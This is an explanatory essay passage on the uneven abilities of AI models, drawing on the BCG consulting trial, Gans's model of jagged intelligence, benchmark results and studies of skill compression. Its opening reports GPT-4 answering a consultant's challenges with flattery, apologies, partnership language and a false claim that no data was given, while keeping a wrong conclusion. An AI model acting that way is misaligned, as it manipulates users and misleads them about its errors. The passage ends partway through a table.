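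When a consultant asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 typically defended its original conclusion with more statistics and detail. If the consultant persisted, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of logical argument, claims to credibility and friendly language, including a "we" that presented the exchange as a partnership. In one reply, GPT-4 apologized for the confusion, then said the consultant hadn't provided any financial data.

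*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the study's sample as 244 consultants, the same number who had GPT-4 in this arm of the trial (119 plus 125). The 72 were therefore probably the ones who questioned GPT-4's answer in the chat. If so, only about 30% questioned it there, though others may have checked it against the notes without typing anything.

Questioning the model in the same chat is a poor test of its answer because it adds no independent evidence. In this case, GPT-4 could justify its choice very well whether or not the choice was right. Going back to the interview notes could have exposed the error. Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral answers instead of confident ones, and using separate AI systems to criticize the first one's output.

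The exchanges can't show how much of the 19-point loss came from persuasion, because nobody randomly assigned consultants to more or less insistent versions of GPT-4. Consultants who questioned the model may still have done better than those who never did, and many of the errors may have come from accepting its first answer.

### How far the result reaches

Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, doubts that the case has a correct answer. Business strategy questions rarely have one, and an adviser who defends an unpopular choice isn't necessarily wrong. But 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the same one of three brands, far more than the third expected from guessing, so the case materials evidently favoured that brand. Even if no answer is correct, GPT-4 moved people away from the conclusion that most of their colleagues reached without it, which would matter to a firm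 that sells its consultants' judgement.

Downes also objects that Randazzo and colleagues studied a model from 2023, an objection that applies to the whole arm. A current model may well solve the Kleding case, so the 19-point loss can't be used to estimate the effect of current systems. The mechanism is harder to dismiss, since it needs only a wrong answer that looks right and a person with little reason to check it. In a January 2026 Google DeepMind paper, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues wrote that leading models still failed at some tasks that most people find simple while matching experts on many hard ones. If Dell'Acqua's argument is right, better models will make fewer such errors, but people will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

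Most participants were early in their careers, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that more experienced managers might respond differently. Across all three conditions, consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to choose the right brand than their longer-serving colleagues. That gap doesn't show that experience protected anyone from GPT-4's mistake, and Candelon and colleagues report that even the consultants who had done best on the baseline task did 17% worse with GPT-4 than without it.

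The setting may have increased reliance on the model. BCG strongly encouraged people in the AI groups to use GPT-4, and consultants in an employer's AI experiment may feel that ignoring the AI would miss the point. In ordinary work, people who distrust the tool for a certain kind of problem can choose not to use it. But ordinary work often has more time pressure, which is another reason to accept an answer that looks finished. The researchers limit their conclusions to workplaces that value quality above speed.

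The preregistration doesn't mention a jagged frontier. This matters little for the loss in this arm, which doesn't depend on that interpretation, but it matters more for the broader picture of the frontier, which does. One case beyond the model's ability and a set of product tasks within it can show that a boundary exists, but they reveal little about its shape.

The last complaint, that the researchers built a single task on which the model would fail, is true. They also wanted consultants to excel at it, which left plenty of room for a loss. If only half the control group had solved the case, misleading the same share of those people would have lowered the success rate by about 11 points instead of 19. But the researchers didn't make the consultants believe GPT-4. Many consultants did worse because they had access to the model, even though they had all the materials, didn't need its answer,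 and had a bonus and their reputation with their managers at stake.

The researchers acknowledge that relying on one task is a limitation, but argue that a single hard problem can do disproportionate damage when people trust AI too much. This is true when later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, even a brilliant marketing plan is wasted if it is for the wrong brand. The trial shows that AI can make skilled, well-motivated professionals worse at a familiar kind of problem, but not how often a firm should expect this to happen. To estimate that, someone would have to draw a random sample of real assignments with answers that experts can verify, and count how often AI turns a right answer into a wrong one.

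## Finding a boundary that is hidden and keeps moving

The consultants who trusted GPT-4 on the clothing case couldn't see that the case lay outside its frontier. A benchmark score would not have helped them, because a score of 90% doesn't show which tasks the model will get wrong. Someone deciding whether to use AI needs to know how reliable it is on the task at hand, how much harm a mistake would do, and how likely they are to notice it.

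Newer models have brought many more tasks inside the frontier. It is less clear whether the frontier has become smoother, and there is little sign that people find a model's failures easier to predict.

### How much of the work has to suit the model

The weighted average applied earlier to the shoe tasks also gives a break-even point. Suppose AI adds a value *G* to each task inside the frontier and subtracts *L* from each task outside it, and the worker can't tell which is which. Using AI for everything then raises the total value of the work only if *p*, the share of tasks inside the frontier, is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*).

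Suppose *G* is 0.25 and *L* is 0.19, both as fractions of what a task is normally worth. These numbers match the 25% time saving and the 19-point loss in the BCG trial, but those results are in different units, so the example is not an estimate for consultants. The threshold is 0.19 / 0.44, or 43%. If a wrong answer does ten times as much damage, *L* is 1.9 and the threshold rises to 1.9 / 2.15, or 88%. Using a model for every task could therefore help in one job and do harm in another, even if the model suits 60% of the tasks in both.

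Suppose the worker can check every answer, always catches the bad ones, and then does those tasks without AI. If checking subtracts 0.05 from the average gain per task, AI adds *p* × 0.25 − 0.05 on average, which is positive once *p* passes 20%. But checking is worthwhile only when it prevents average losses of more than 0.05 per task.

| Illustrative thresholds for the inside share | A wrong answer costs 0.19 | A wrong answer costs 1.9 |
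|---|---|---|
| Unchecked use beats no AI above | 43% | 88% |
| Checked use beats no AI above | 20% | 20% |
| Unchecked use beats checked use above | 74% | 97% |

The last row resembles Dell'Acqua's argument that better AI gives people less reason to check it. Real checks are also less reliable than this one, since many consultants read GPT-4's reasoning and still missed the error.

### Why an average score can flatter a model

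The worker in this example knows the inside share, but real users have to guess it. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, analyses this information problem in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). He assumes that users care about reliability on one particular task but can observe only general signs of quality, such as benchmark scores and anecdotes.

In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, and the answers follow a random path along the line. Neighbouring tasks usually have similar answers, and the differences tend to grow with distance. The AI has the right answer at scattered points. For a task between two of these points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between their answers.

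If the nearest known points are at distances *a* and *b* on either side of the task, the expected squared error is *ab* / (*a* + *b*). This is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two known points. The user can't see the known points, so a task next to one of them looks the same as a task in the middle of a wide gap.

Gans compares the AI to a bridge on pylons, with spans that alternate between 2 and 8 metres. Long spans sag more and are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who accepts an average of up to 6 metres should stay off the bridge, even though its 5-metre average span looks safe.

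If the known points lie at random along the line, the gap around a typical task is on average twice as long as the average gap, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. A benchmark that tested every gap once would then show half the error that users encounter. The factor of two comes from the assumption of random scatter, not from data. A benchmark with the same mix of tasks as the user's own work would not have this bias.

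Gans's formulas also show how much seeing the gaps would help. Suppose an exactly right answer is worth 1, not using the AI is worth 0, and an answer's value falls in proportion to its expected squared error. With the 6-metre tolerance, someone who uses the AI for everything on this bridge loses about 0.13 per task. Someone with the same AI who could see the pylons would use it only on all of the short spans and on the first and last 1.2 metres of each long one, and would gain about 0.24 per task.

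In this model, a bigger and better AI has more known points. If the number of pylons doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but a traveller still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. The experienced average falls to 3.4 metres, so the person who accepts 6 can now cross without looking. Someone who accepts only 3 might see the average span of 2.5 metres, start using the AI, and be disappointed. Gans concludes that growth makes an AI more reliable everywhere but no less uneven in relative terms.

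That conclusion depends on new knowledge arriving at random. Developers can also target the weakest areas. Gans shows that the benefit of a new point in the middle of a gap grows with the square of the gap's length. On the original bridge, a new pylon under an 8-metre span would reduce the average error 16 times as much as one under a 2-metre span. So whether unevenness shrinks depends on where developers direct their effort.

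### What one task reveals about the next

Nobody can see the gaps directly, so people learn where an AI is reliable by using it and checking the results. Gans represents such a person as having an estimate of the AI's error on every possible task. When the AI does better or worse than expected on one task, the person also changes their estimates for others, in proportion to how similar they think those tasks are:

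change in estimate = surprise × similarity / (uncertainty about the task they tried + noise in the check).

In an invented example, the uncertainty is 1 and the noise is 0.25. If the AI's error on a press release is 10 points lower than expected, the person lowers by 6.4 points their estimate of its error on another press release (similarity 0.8). They lower their estimate for a pricing analysis (similarity 0.1) by only 0.8 points.

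People can learn the boundary quickly if their tasks vary in only a few ways, such as filling in the same template every week. Open-ended work varies in many more ways, so the boundary takes far more trials to map. Gans derives a minimum rate at which uncertainty shrinks for someone who deliberately tries the AI on whatever they are least sure about. Few people can do that where mistakes have serious consequences.

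Cautious users also miss improvements if they stop giving the AI tasks that an old version did badly. Gans proves that, if users learn only about sufficiently similar tasks, an improvement changes nothing for them until they try a task close to it. A better model can therefore disappoint people because it fails on tasks they now trust it with, or because they no longer give it tasks that it can now do well.

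Gans's account is a theory, but a recent benchmark offers some evidence on how well an AI model's result on one task predicts its result on a similar one. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They made three variants of each question by changing details like names, word order or layout while keeping the logic the same. The researchers, all at Google, put the resulting 136 families of four questions to 18 models six times each.

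A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the other three. Among the 12 best models, the chance of consistently solving all four versions was only 2 to 8 percentage points higher than if failures on them had been unrelated. In most cases where a model made any mistakes on a set of four, it made them on just one version and solved the other three on all six attempts.

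Someone who saw a model answer three of these questions correctly would therefore know little about whether it would get the fourth right. The researchers kept only questions and variants that at least one model in a test panel had failed, which may make failures look more scattered than they are in ordinary use. Still, if real tasks follow the same pattern, experience with similar tasks is a weaker guide to how a model will perform than most people would assume.

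### Newer models do much more

As models improve, the frontier could move outward, become smoother, or become easier to predict. These changes don't have to happen together, and the evidence is much stronger for outward movement than for the other two.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much freelance work AI agents could do alone. An agent is a model that carries out a long series of steps using software tools. The study used 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time.

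In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for that model. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, so more than half of the year's gain came with one release.

That is a very large change in 13 months, though most projects still fail. With the invented costs used earlier, a 41% success rate would be more than high enough for a client who checks the work, but slightly too low for one who doesn't. The index leaves out projects that require talking to people, physical labour or waiting for results, so it probably overstates the share of all freelance work that agents can do.

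Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve all of the test's environments, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

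The software around the model caused the nearly 30-point gap between the two setups. OpenAI had earlier improved GPT-5.6's score on the same test with two settings, one that retains the model's reasoning between steps and one that compacts its record of earlier work. A task can therefore lie outside the frontier for one user and inside it for another, even when both use the same model.

### Whether the frontier has become smoother

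A frontier can move outward without becoming smoother. On freelance projects that involve days of professional work, Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 20.8%. But GPT-6 Astra was more consistent on *Humanity's First Exam*, whose questions take most people about a minute. It got 83.4% of the question families right every time, compared with 73.7% for Fable 5.2.

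The exam's best-known result is that models score lower when they have to be consistent. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%.

A drop like this is partly arithmetic, because a model must give 16 correct answers in a row to pass a family. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers independently had a 97.8% chance of being right, it would pass only about 70% of the families. It passed 92.4% because it got the same few questions wrong almost every time and was very consistent on the rest. For this model, rewording a question matters much more than asking it again. Across all 18 models, rewording and repetition contributed about equally to failures.

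The drop describes models at one moment, so it doesn't show whether unevenness is shrinking. Comparing successive versions is more informative. The table gives the share of question families that each model did not consistently get right, calculated from the success rates that Kelly and colleagues report.

| Kind of question | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
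| Mathematics and algorithms (40 families) | 29.2% | 16.7% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| Reasoning and language (18) | 18.5% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Space and position (27) | 66.6% | 25.7% | 16.0% | 9.9% |
| Vision (51) | 69.5% | 37.6% | 26.1% | 9.8% |

The gap between the best and worst kinds of question fell from 51 points to 21 between the two Claude models, and from 19 to 9 between the two OpenAI models, so both became more even in absolute terms. Gans's claim is about relative unevenness, and on that measure the results conflict. Fable 5.1 failed its worst kind of question about 3.8 times as often as its best, and Fable 5.2 about 2.3 times as often. For the OpenAI models the ratio rose from 3.5 to 6.5, but the 6.5 depends on a failure rate of 1.7% among 40 families, which is equivalent to less than one family.

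Evidence from longer tasks is less encouraging. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, cited by Kelly and colleagues, found that agents' consistency had improved more slowly than their accuracy. Progress also varies widely between tests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 gained 37 points over Fable 5.1 on a test of simulated robotics and less than 5 on one test of knowledge work. The tests differ in difficulty, so these gains can't be compared directly, but they show why one headline number is a poor forecast for a particular job.

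Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues argue that stronger models perform more unevenly in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026). Their benchmark has 155 open-ended questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force of nature. On each question, a model proposes ideas until one is incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score is the number of valid ideas. Weak models produced a few ideas on nearly every question, while the strongest produced a large number on some questions and few on others. Each of the strongest models also did better in some sciences than in others.

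This is weaker evidence of growing unevenness than it seems. A count can't go below zero and has no upper limit here, so its spread will usually grow with its average. Even if each model's chance of running out of ideas were the same at every step and on every question, a stronger model would have a wider range of counts. Comparing the spread relative to the average would be fairer.

The benchmark also measures how many ideas a model can produce, not whether they are good. An idea needed a score of only 15 out of 100 from another model to pass the coherence check, and no one tested the ideas in a laboratory. The models were also old when the paper appeared in May 2026; the strongest included OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

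The paper's more useful finding is that different models have different strengths. Combinations of models produced more valid ideas than any single model, which suggests that users can reduce unevenness themselves if they first find out which model is best at each task.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

One explanation for the unevenness is that models can practise some skills much more than others. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and cofounder of OpenAI, argues in his November 2025 blog post *Verifiability* that AI improves fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check.

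The argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. For this to work, according to Karpathy, the model must be able to start over, make a great many attempts, and receive an automatic score for each. Mathematics problems and computer programs often meet all three conditions, but a business strategy doesn't, because its results may take years and nobody can replay the market. A model has to learn skills it can't practise this way as a side effect of other training or by imitating human examples.

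In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy adds that this training makes abilities "spike" around checkable subjects. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) generalizes the idea. Training can make only a limited number of changes to a model, and most go to whatever reduces the measured error efficiently. Abilities that barely affect this error, or that appear rarely in the data, get fewer changes. In Gans's bridge analogy, builders add new pylons where building is easiest instead of under the longest spans.

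Some results from *Humanity's First Exam* fit this explanation. Models can spend more or less effort on reasoning, which means working through intermediate steps before answering. Karpathy says they learned to reason this way by practicing on checkable problems. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its consistent success rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematics and algorithms, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. It was therefore worse at mathematics and algorithms than at vision with low effort, but much better at them with high effort.

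But AI can still fail at tasks whose answers are checkable. Counting the mugs in a picture has a definite answer, and three-quarters of the wrong answers in the exam were errors of visual perception. Computer code is checkable too, yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's coding agents as uneven at AI research, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents fail 75% of complex tasks that involve programming the software that runs trained models.

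The *Remote Labor Index* raises the opposite difficulty. No computer can reliably judge whether a client would accept a building design or an animation, so Mazeika and colleagues used human evaluators. The best score still rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, although progress should have been slow if only automatic checking mattered. Either practice on checkable tasks carries over to other work, or developers have found ways to score work that once needed human judgement. Karpathy's explanation probably accounts for some of the tasks AI does unusually well, but it doesn't reliably predict which tasks will stay outside the frontier.

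### Whether people can see failures coming

An uneven model would do less harm if people knew when to doubt it. How hard a task seems was a misleading guide on *Humanity's First Exam*. People did worst on mathematics and algorithms (76% correct) and best on vision (84%), while models scored 98% on mathematics and algorithms and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the kinds that people found easier tended to be harder for models. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

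The two groups answered partly different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The researchers also looked for questions that seem absurdly easy and still defeat a model, which may have exaggerated the reversal. Even so, the results are a reason not to trust a model with a task just because it looks simple. They don't show that people are more reliable. The human testers got 91% of the original questions in the final exam right without calculators or other tools, and nobody checked whether they would be consistent over 16 answers.

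Hedging in a model's answer could also warn the user that the answer may be wrong. According to an AI judge that labelled the wrong answers on the exam, Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The judge didn't label correct answers, so it is unknown whether the models hedge less when they are right. If they hedge just as often, hedging doesn't help users identify wrong answers.

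Many of the errors were also hard to notice. In 40% of the cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In others, the model answered the familiar version of a riddle even though one of its conditions had been changed. GPT-4 made a similar mistake on the clothing case, missing a detail that changed the answer.

Asking another model is of limited help, because different models often fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of 108 attempts at it were wrong. On the other three versions combined, the models failed only 11 times. At least on questions like these, agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked independently.

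*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting every claim that AI can't do something whenever a new model appears. For the consulting case, the simplest retest is to give the spreadsheet and interview notes to a current model and see which brand it picks. A correct answer would mean the case is now inside the frontier, but not that people have become better at spotting wrong answers. To test that, researchers would need a new case that a current model gets wrong, and consultants who don't know the model gets it wrong.

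## Why weaker and newer workers usually gain more

In the support-agent study, less skilled and newer agents resolved about 30% more issues per hour with the AI assistant, while the best agents gained very little. Weaker writers in Noy and Zhang's study and weaker consultants in the product arm of the BCG trial also seemed to gain more than their stronger colleagues. This pattern, in which AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers, is called skill compression.

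Weaker and newer workers probably gain more because AI offers everyone work of about the same standard, which is most useful to people whose own work is furthest below it. This holds only if the AI's work is usually good enough to accept. If users have to pick out the good suggestions or catch the bad ones, stronger users can gain more, and weaker ones can do worse than they would without AI.

### What the support agents gained

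According to Savchuk, the assistant learned from millions of transcripts of earlier conversations what the most successful agents did. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines, could ignore its suggestions.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that the assistant helped agents resolve 15% more issues per hour on average. Agents finished chats sooner, handled more of them per hour and solved a slightly larger share of the problems. The 2023 working paper reported an average gain of 14% and gains of up to 35% for the least skilled, and many articles still quote those figures.

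The gains depended on experience as well as skill. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled and experienced agents worked a little faster with the assistant, but the quality of their service fell slightly.

### How the best agents' habits could spread

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. Much of what a good agent knows, such as which question to ask first when a customer describes a vague fault, is hard to put in a training manual. An interview with Raymond on the blog of Intercom, which sells customer-support software, also attributes the gains to less skilled agents adopting good practices they hadn't yet worked out for themselves.

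The study's evidence for this varies in strength. Agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more, as expected if the suggestions were useful. But agents chose how closely to follow them, so those who found the suggestions most helpful may have used them more.

Less skilled agents also began to write more like highly skilled ones, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI. But they would have done so even if they were only pasting in the AI's suggestions without learning anything.

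Software outages provide a better test of learning, because agents had no suggestions to paste. Agents who had been using the assistant still worked faster during outages than before they received it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned some of the habits.

The gains were also largest for moderately rare problems. Agents already know how to handle common problems, and the assistant has too few examples of very rare ones. A single agent seldom sees a given moderately rare problem, but it comes up often enough across the whole firm for the assistant to learn the answer.

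This explanation also accounts for the small gains of the best agents, since many of the suggestions came from people like them. If the best agents leave, or start accepting suggestions slightly worse than their own replies, future versions of the assistant will have worse examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson told Savchuk that a smart company would pay its best people enough to keep them, so that the system can go on learning from them.

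### A simple model of compression

Suppose a worker's own work on a task is worth *h* and the AI's is worth *a*. A worker who always uses the better of the two gains

gain = max(0, *a* − *h*).

The table shows three workers whose own work is worth 3, 5 and 7, with an AI whose work is worth 6.

| Worker | Own work | Uses the better of the two | Always copies the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 3 | 6 (gain of 3) | 6 (gain of 3) |
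| Middle | 5 | 6 (gain of 1) | 6 (gain of 1) |
| Best | 7 | 7 (no gain) | 6 (loss of 1) |
| Gap between best and weakest | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The support agents' results fall between the last two columns. The weakest agents gained a lot, while the best gained little and lost some quality, as would happen if they sometimes accepted replies worse than their own. The result for moderately rare problems also fits, because *a* exceeds *h* by the most on those problems.

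Most of Noy and Zhang's writers submitted ChatGPT's text with few changes, which resembles the case in the last column. The best worker's loss is clearer in Choi and Schwarcz's study of law exams, where AI helped the weakest students enormously but the strongest did worse with it.

The model leaves out time. A writer who gets an equally good text in half the time has gained even if *a* equals *h*. The model also treats a job as one task, although AI may help with only part of it.

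Benzell and Myers's *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) models workers whose skill differs from task to task. In the model, AI's effect on inequality depends on how good the AI is and on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

Even if one AI model narrows the gap between two workers, a better model may still widen it. In a simplified example with two tasks, Ana scores 7 at drafting and 4 at dealing with clients, for a total of 11, while Ben scores 3 and 6, for a total of 9. An AI that drafts at level 5 raises Ben's total to 11, equal to Ana's. An AI that drafts at level 7 raises his total to 13, which puts him 2 points ahead, because Ana already drafts at that level and gains nothing. If Ana had been better at both tasks, with scores of 7 and 6 against Ben's 3 and 4, the gap would have shrunk from 6 points without AI to 4 with the first model and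 2 with the second.

### Did the weaker consultants really gain more?

The BCG trial's evidence that lower-scoring consultants gain more from AI is much weaker than it looks. The 2023 working paper reported that consultants in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 43% with GPT-4, compared with 17% for the top half. The journal version charts a similar comparison and concludes that AI may be a significant equalizer.

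The comparison covers only consultants who had AI and measures how much their scores rose from the baseline task, inventing a drink without AI, to the main task, launching a shoe with AI. The researchers split people into halves by their scores on the drink task, which depended partly on luck, such as a generous grader or a good idea that came early. The bottom half had worse luck on average than the top half. Luck doesn't carry over to the next task, so the bottom half would have caught up somewhat even without AI, an effect called regression to the mean.

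The journal version's regressions suggest that the effect was large. Among consultants in the same condition, those who scored one point higher on the drink task scored, on average, only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe task.

Suppose the bottom half averaged 4 on the drink task and the top half 5 (the real averages may differ), and that AI helped everyone equally. The gap should then shrink from 1 point on the drink task to about 0.17 on the shoe task. Consultants with AI averaged about 5.77 on the shoe task, so the two halves would score roughly 5.68 and 5.86. Those scores are 42% and 17% higher than their drink-task scores, almost exactly the published improvements, even though AI helped both halves equally in this example.

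The 0.17 is an average over consultants with and without AI, and the link between the two tasks may have been stronger among those without it. But even if the drink score predicted nothing for the roughly two-thirds who had AI, the figure for the others would be only about 0.5, and about half of the gap would still have closed without AI.

The final scores don't show compression either. Their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, was 0.45 points without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training. AI could still have helped weaker consultants more while adding a new source of variation, since some people used it better than others. A fair test would compare bottom-half consultants who had AI with bottom-half consultants who didn't, and do the same for the top half. The trial's control group makes this possible, but the chart omits it.

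Noy and Zhang's result is more reliable because they compared people with and without ChatGPT. In the control group, people who wrote a good first text tended to write a good second one, but this link was much weaker among those who had ChatGPT for the second text. Luck affects both groups equally, so it can't explain the difference.

Grouping the support agents by experience avoids the problem in another way, because bad luck can temporarily lower an agent's performance score but not their time in the job.

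### A randomized trial with support agents

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a similar assistant among 5,940 support agents who had worked for less than a year on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of the agents saw an AI diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. They could send, edit or ignore these suggestions, with sending taking one click, and they used them in about a fifth of their chats.

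Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Average customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Alibaba's rules still determined what agents could offer, which limited how much the assistant could improve the solutions.

These averages are trustworthy because Alibaba assigned the assistant at random. The researchers also report effects for five groups of agents, sorted by their ratings in the previous four weeks.

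| Agents by earlier rating | Share of chats with AI suggestions | Average rating before, with access | Average rating during, with access | Change | Reported effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second | 25% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Third | 22% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18% | 3.64 | 3.67 | +0.03 | −0.02 (may be chance) |
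| Highest fifth | 18% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

Taken at face value, the reported effects mean that AI help sharply narrowed the gap between workers, because the weakest improved a lot and the strongest got worse. Customers of the best agents also came back slightly more often with the same problem.

However, regression to the mean is a serious concern here too. The researchers sorted agents by an average of only about 37 ratings each, and individual ratings varied widely. Some agents in the lowest fifth must have been unlucky, and their ratings should have recovered even without AI. If the analysis had subtracted the recovery of similar agents in the control group, the effect for the lowest fifth should be clearly smaller than the change in their ratings, but the two numbers are almost identical.

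The published regression seems to explain why. It allows the effect of AI to differ between the five groups, but it has no term for how each group's ratings would have changed without AI. The reported effects therefore probably mix compression with ordinary recovery from bad luck, and the losses at the top probably include some good luck that didn't last. Comparing each fifth with the same fifth of the control group would show how much of the change came from AI.

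Ni and colleagues looked for reasons the best agents might do worse and found little sign that they copied bad suggestions. These agents used the assistant much less than the weakest ones, and the suggestions they received were about as accurate. But agents on Taobao handle several chats at once, and the best ones seemed to spend more time in other chats when they used the assistant. They also replied more slowly later in a conversation. The evidence on time spent in other chats is only weakly significant and comes from the same kind of regression. If the explanation is right, AI can make strong workers perform worse by disrupting a good routine, even when its suggestions are fine.

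### People with less education

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, avoided the problem of luck by comparing people with different amounts of education. They recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The lower-education group had finished high school and completed less than half of a further degree, if they had started one. The higher-education group had completed more than half of a further degree.

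Participants received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance store. They had to read a short report containing text, a chart and a table, then write back explaining the cause and proposing a solution. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded.

| Result | Lower education | Higher education | Gap |
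|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Score with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Found the cause without AI | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Found the cause with AI | 84% | 88% | 4 points |
| Later score without help, no earlier AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Later score without help, after using AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Scores are in standard deviations, where zero is the average for the lower-education group without AI. AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between the education groups on the main task. Less-educated people with AI also did much better than more-educated people without it.

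This is the best evidence for compression among the studies discussed here. Each education group had its own control group, and the researchers had registered the comparison in advance. About a third of the eligible people didn't finish, but completion rates were similar with and without AI. Using an AI model to grade the answers could favour AI-written text, but two economics students who graded a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used AI gave scores very similar to the model's.

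The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up in which everyone had to explain the cause of the problem again and answer two multiple-choice questions without AI. In the lower-education group, those who had used AI outscored those who hadn't by only 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 1.24 on the task itself, so most of the gain depended on having the assistant. The follow-up also covered the same case just a few minutes later, so it gives little evidence of whether people could solve a new problem.

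How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Among those who asked it for a lot of help, those who took their time on the task and those who rushed did equally well while they had AI. In the follow-up, those who had taken their time scored 0.73, compared with 0.07 for those who had rushed. The researchers didn't assign people to take their time, so part of the difference may be due to motivation or ability.

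A small gap may have remained because people used the assistant differently. In the chat logs, people with more education gave it more detailed instructions and more often combined its text with their own, while people with less education were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in its whole answer. Pasting worked well here because the assistant's answer was usually good.

### When stronger users gain more

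In a field experiment in Kenya, AI advice widened the gap between stronger and weaker small businesses. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some owners access to an AI assistant for business advice. According to Cruces and colleagues, the advice had no significant effect on revenue and profits on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost. Regression to the mean can't explain this, since it would have narrowed the gap.

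*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI learning materials in a university course, proposes that in the studies where AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger users, it either supplied expertise the weaker users lacked or did a task it reliably did well. The Kenyan owners, by contrast, received open-ended advice and had to decide which of it to act on.

Choosing well among an AI's suggestions takes the same judgement that makes someone good at the job. Suppose an AI makes five suggestions, one worth 10 and four worth nothing. A strong worker, whose own work is worth 7, recognizes the good suggestion 90% of the time and averages 9. A weak worker, whose own work is worth 3, can only guess and averages 2. The strong worker gains 2 points and the weak one loses 1, so the gap grows from 4 to 7. The weak worker would do better without the AI, but may not know that.

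Having to choose which suggestions to follow isn't enough to make stronger workers gain more, though. The support agents could also accept or reject every suggestion, and the weaker ones still gained most. The result seems to depend on how often an average suggestion is worth accepting. A suggested reply to a routine question is usually fine, and if it isn't, the customer will soon object, while a bad plan to cut prices or sell a new product may take months to fail.

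A similar calculation applies to catching errors. Suppose a correct AI answer is worth 8 and a wrong one nothing, unless the worker notices the error and does the task without AI. The strong worker catches 90% of wrong answers and the weak one catches 10%. If the AI is right with probability *p*, a worker's average output is

8*p* + (1 − *p*) × (chance of catching an error) × *h*.

| AI is right | Weak worker | Strong worker | Gap |
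|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
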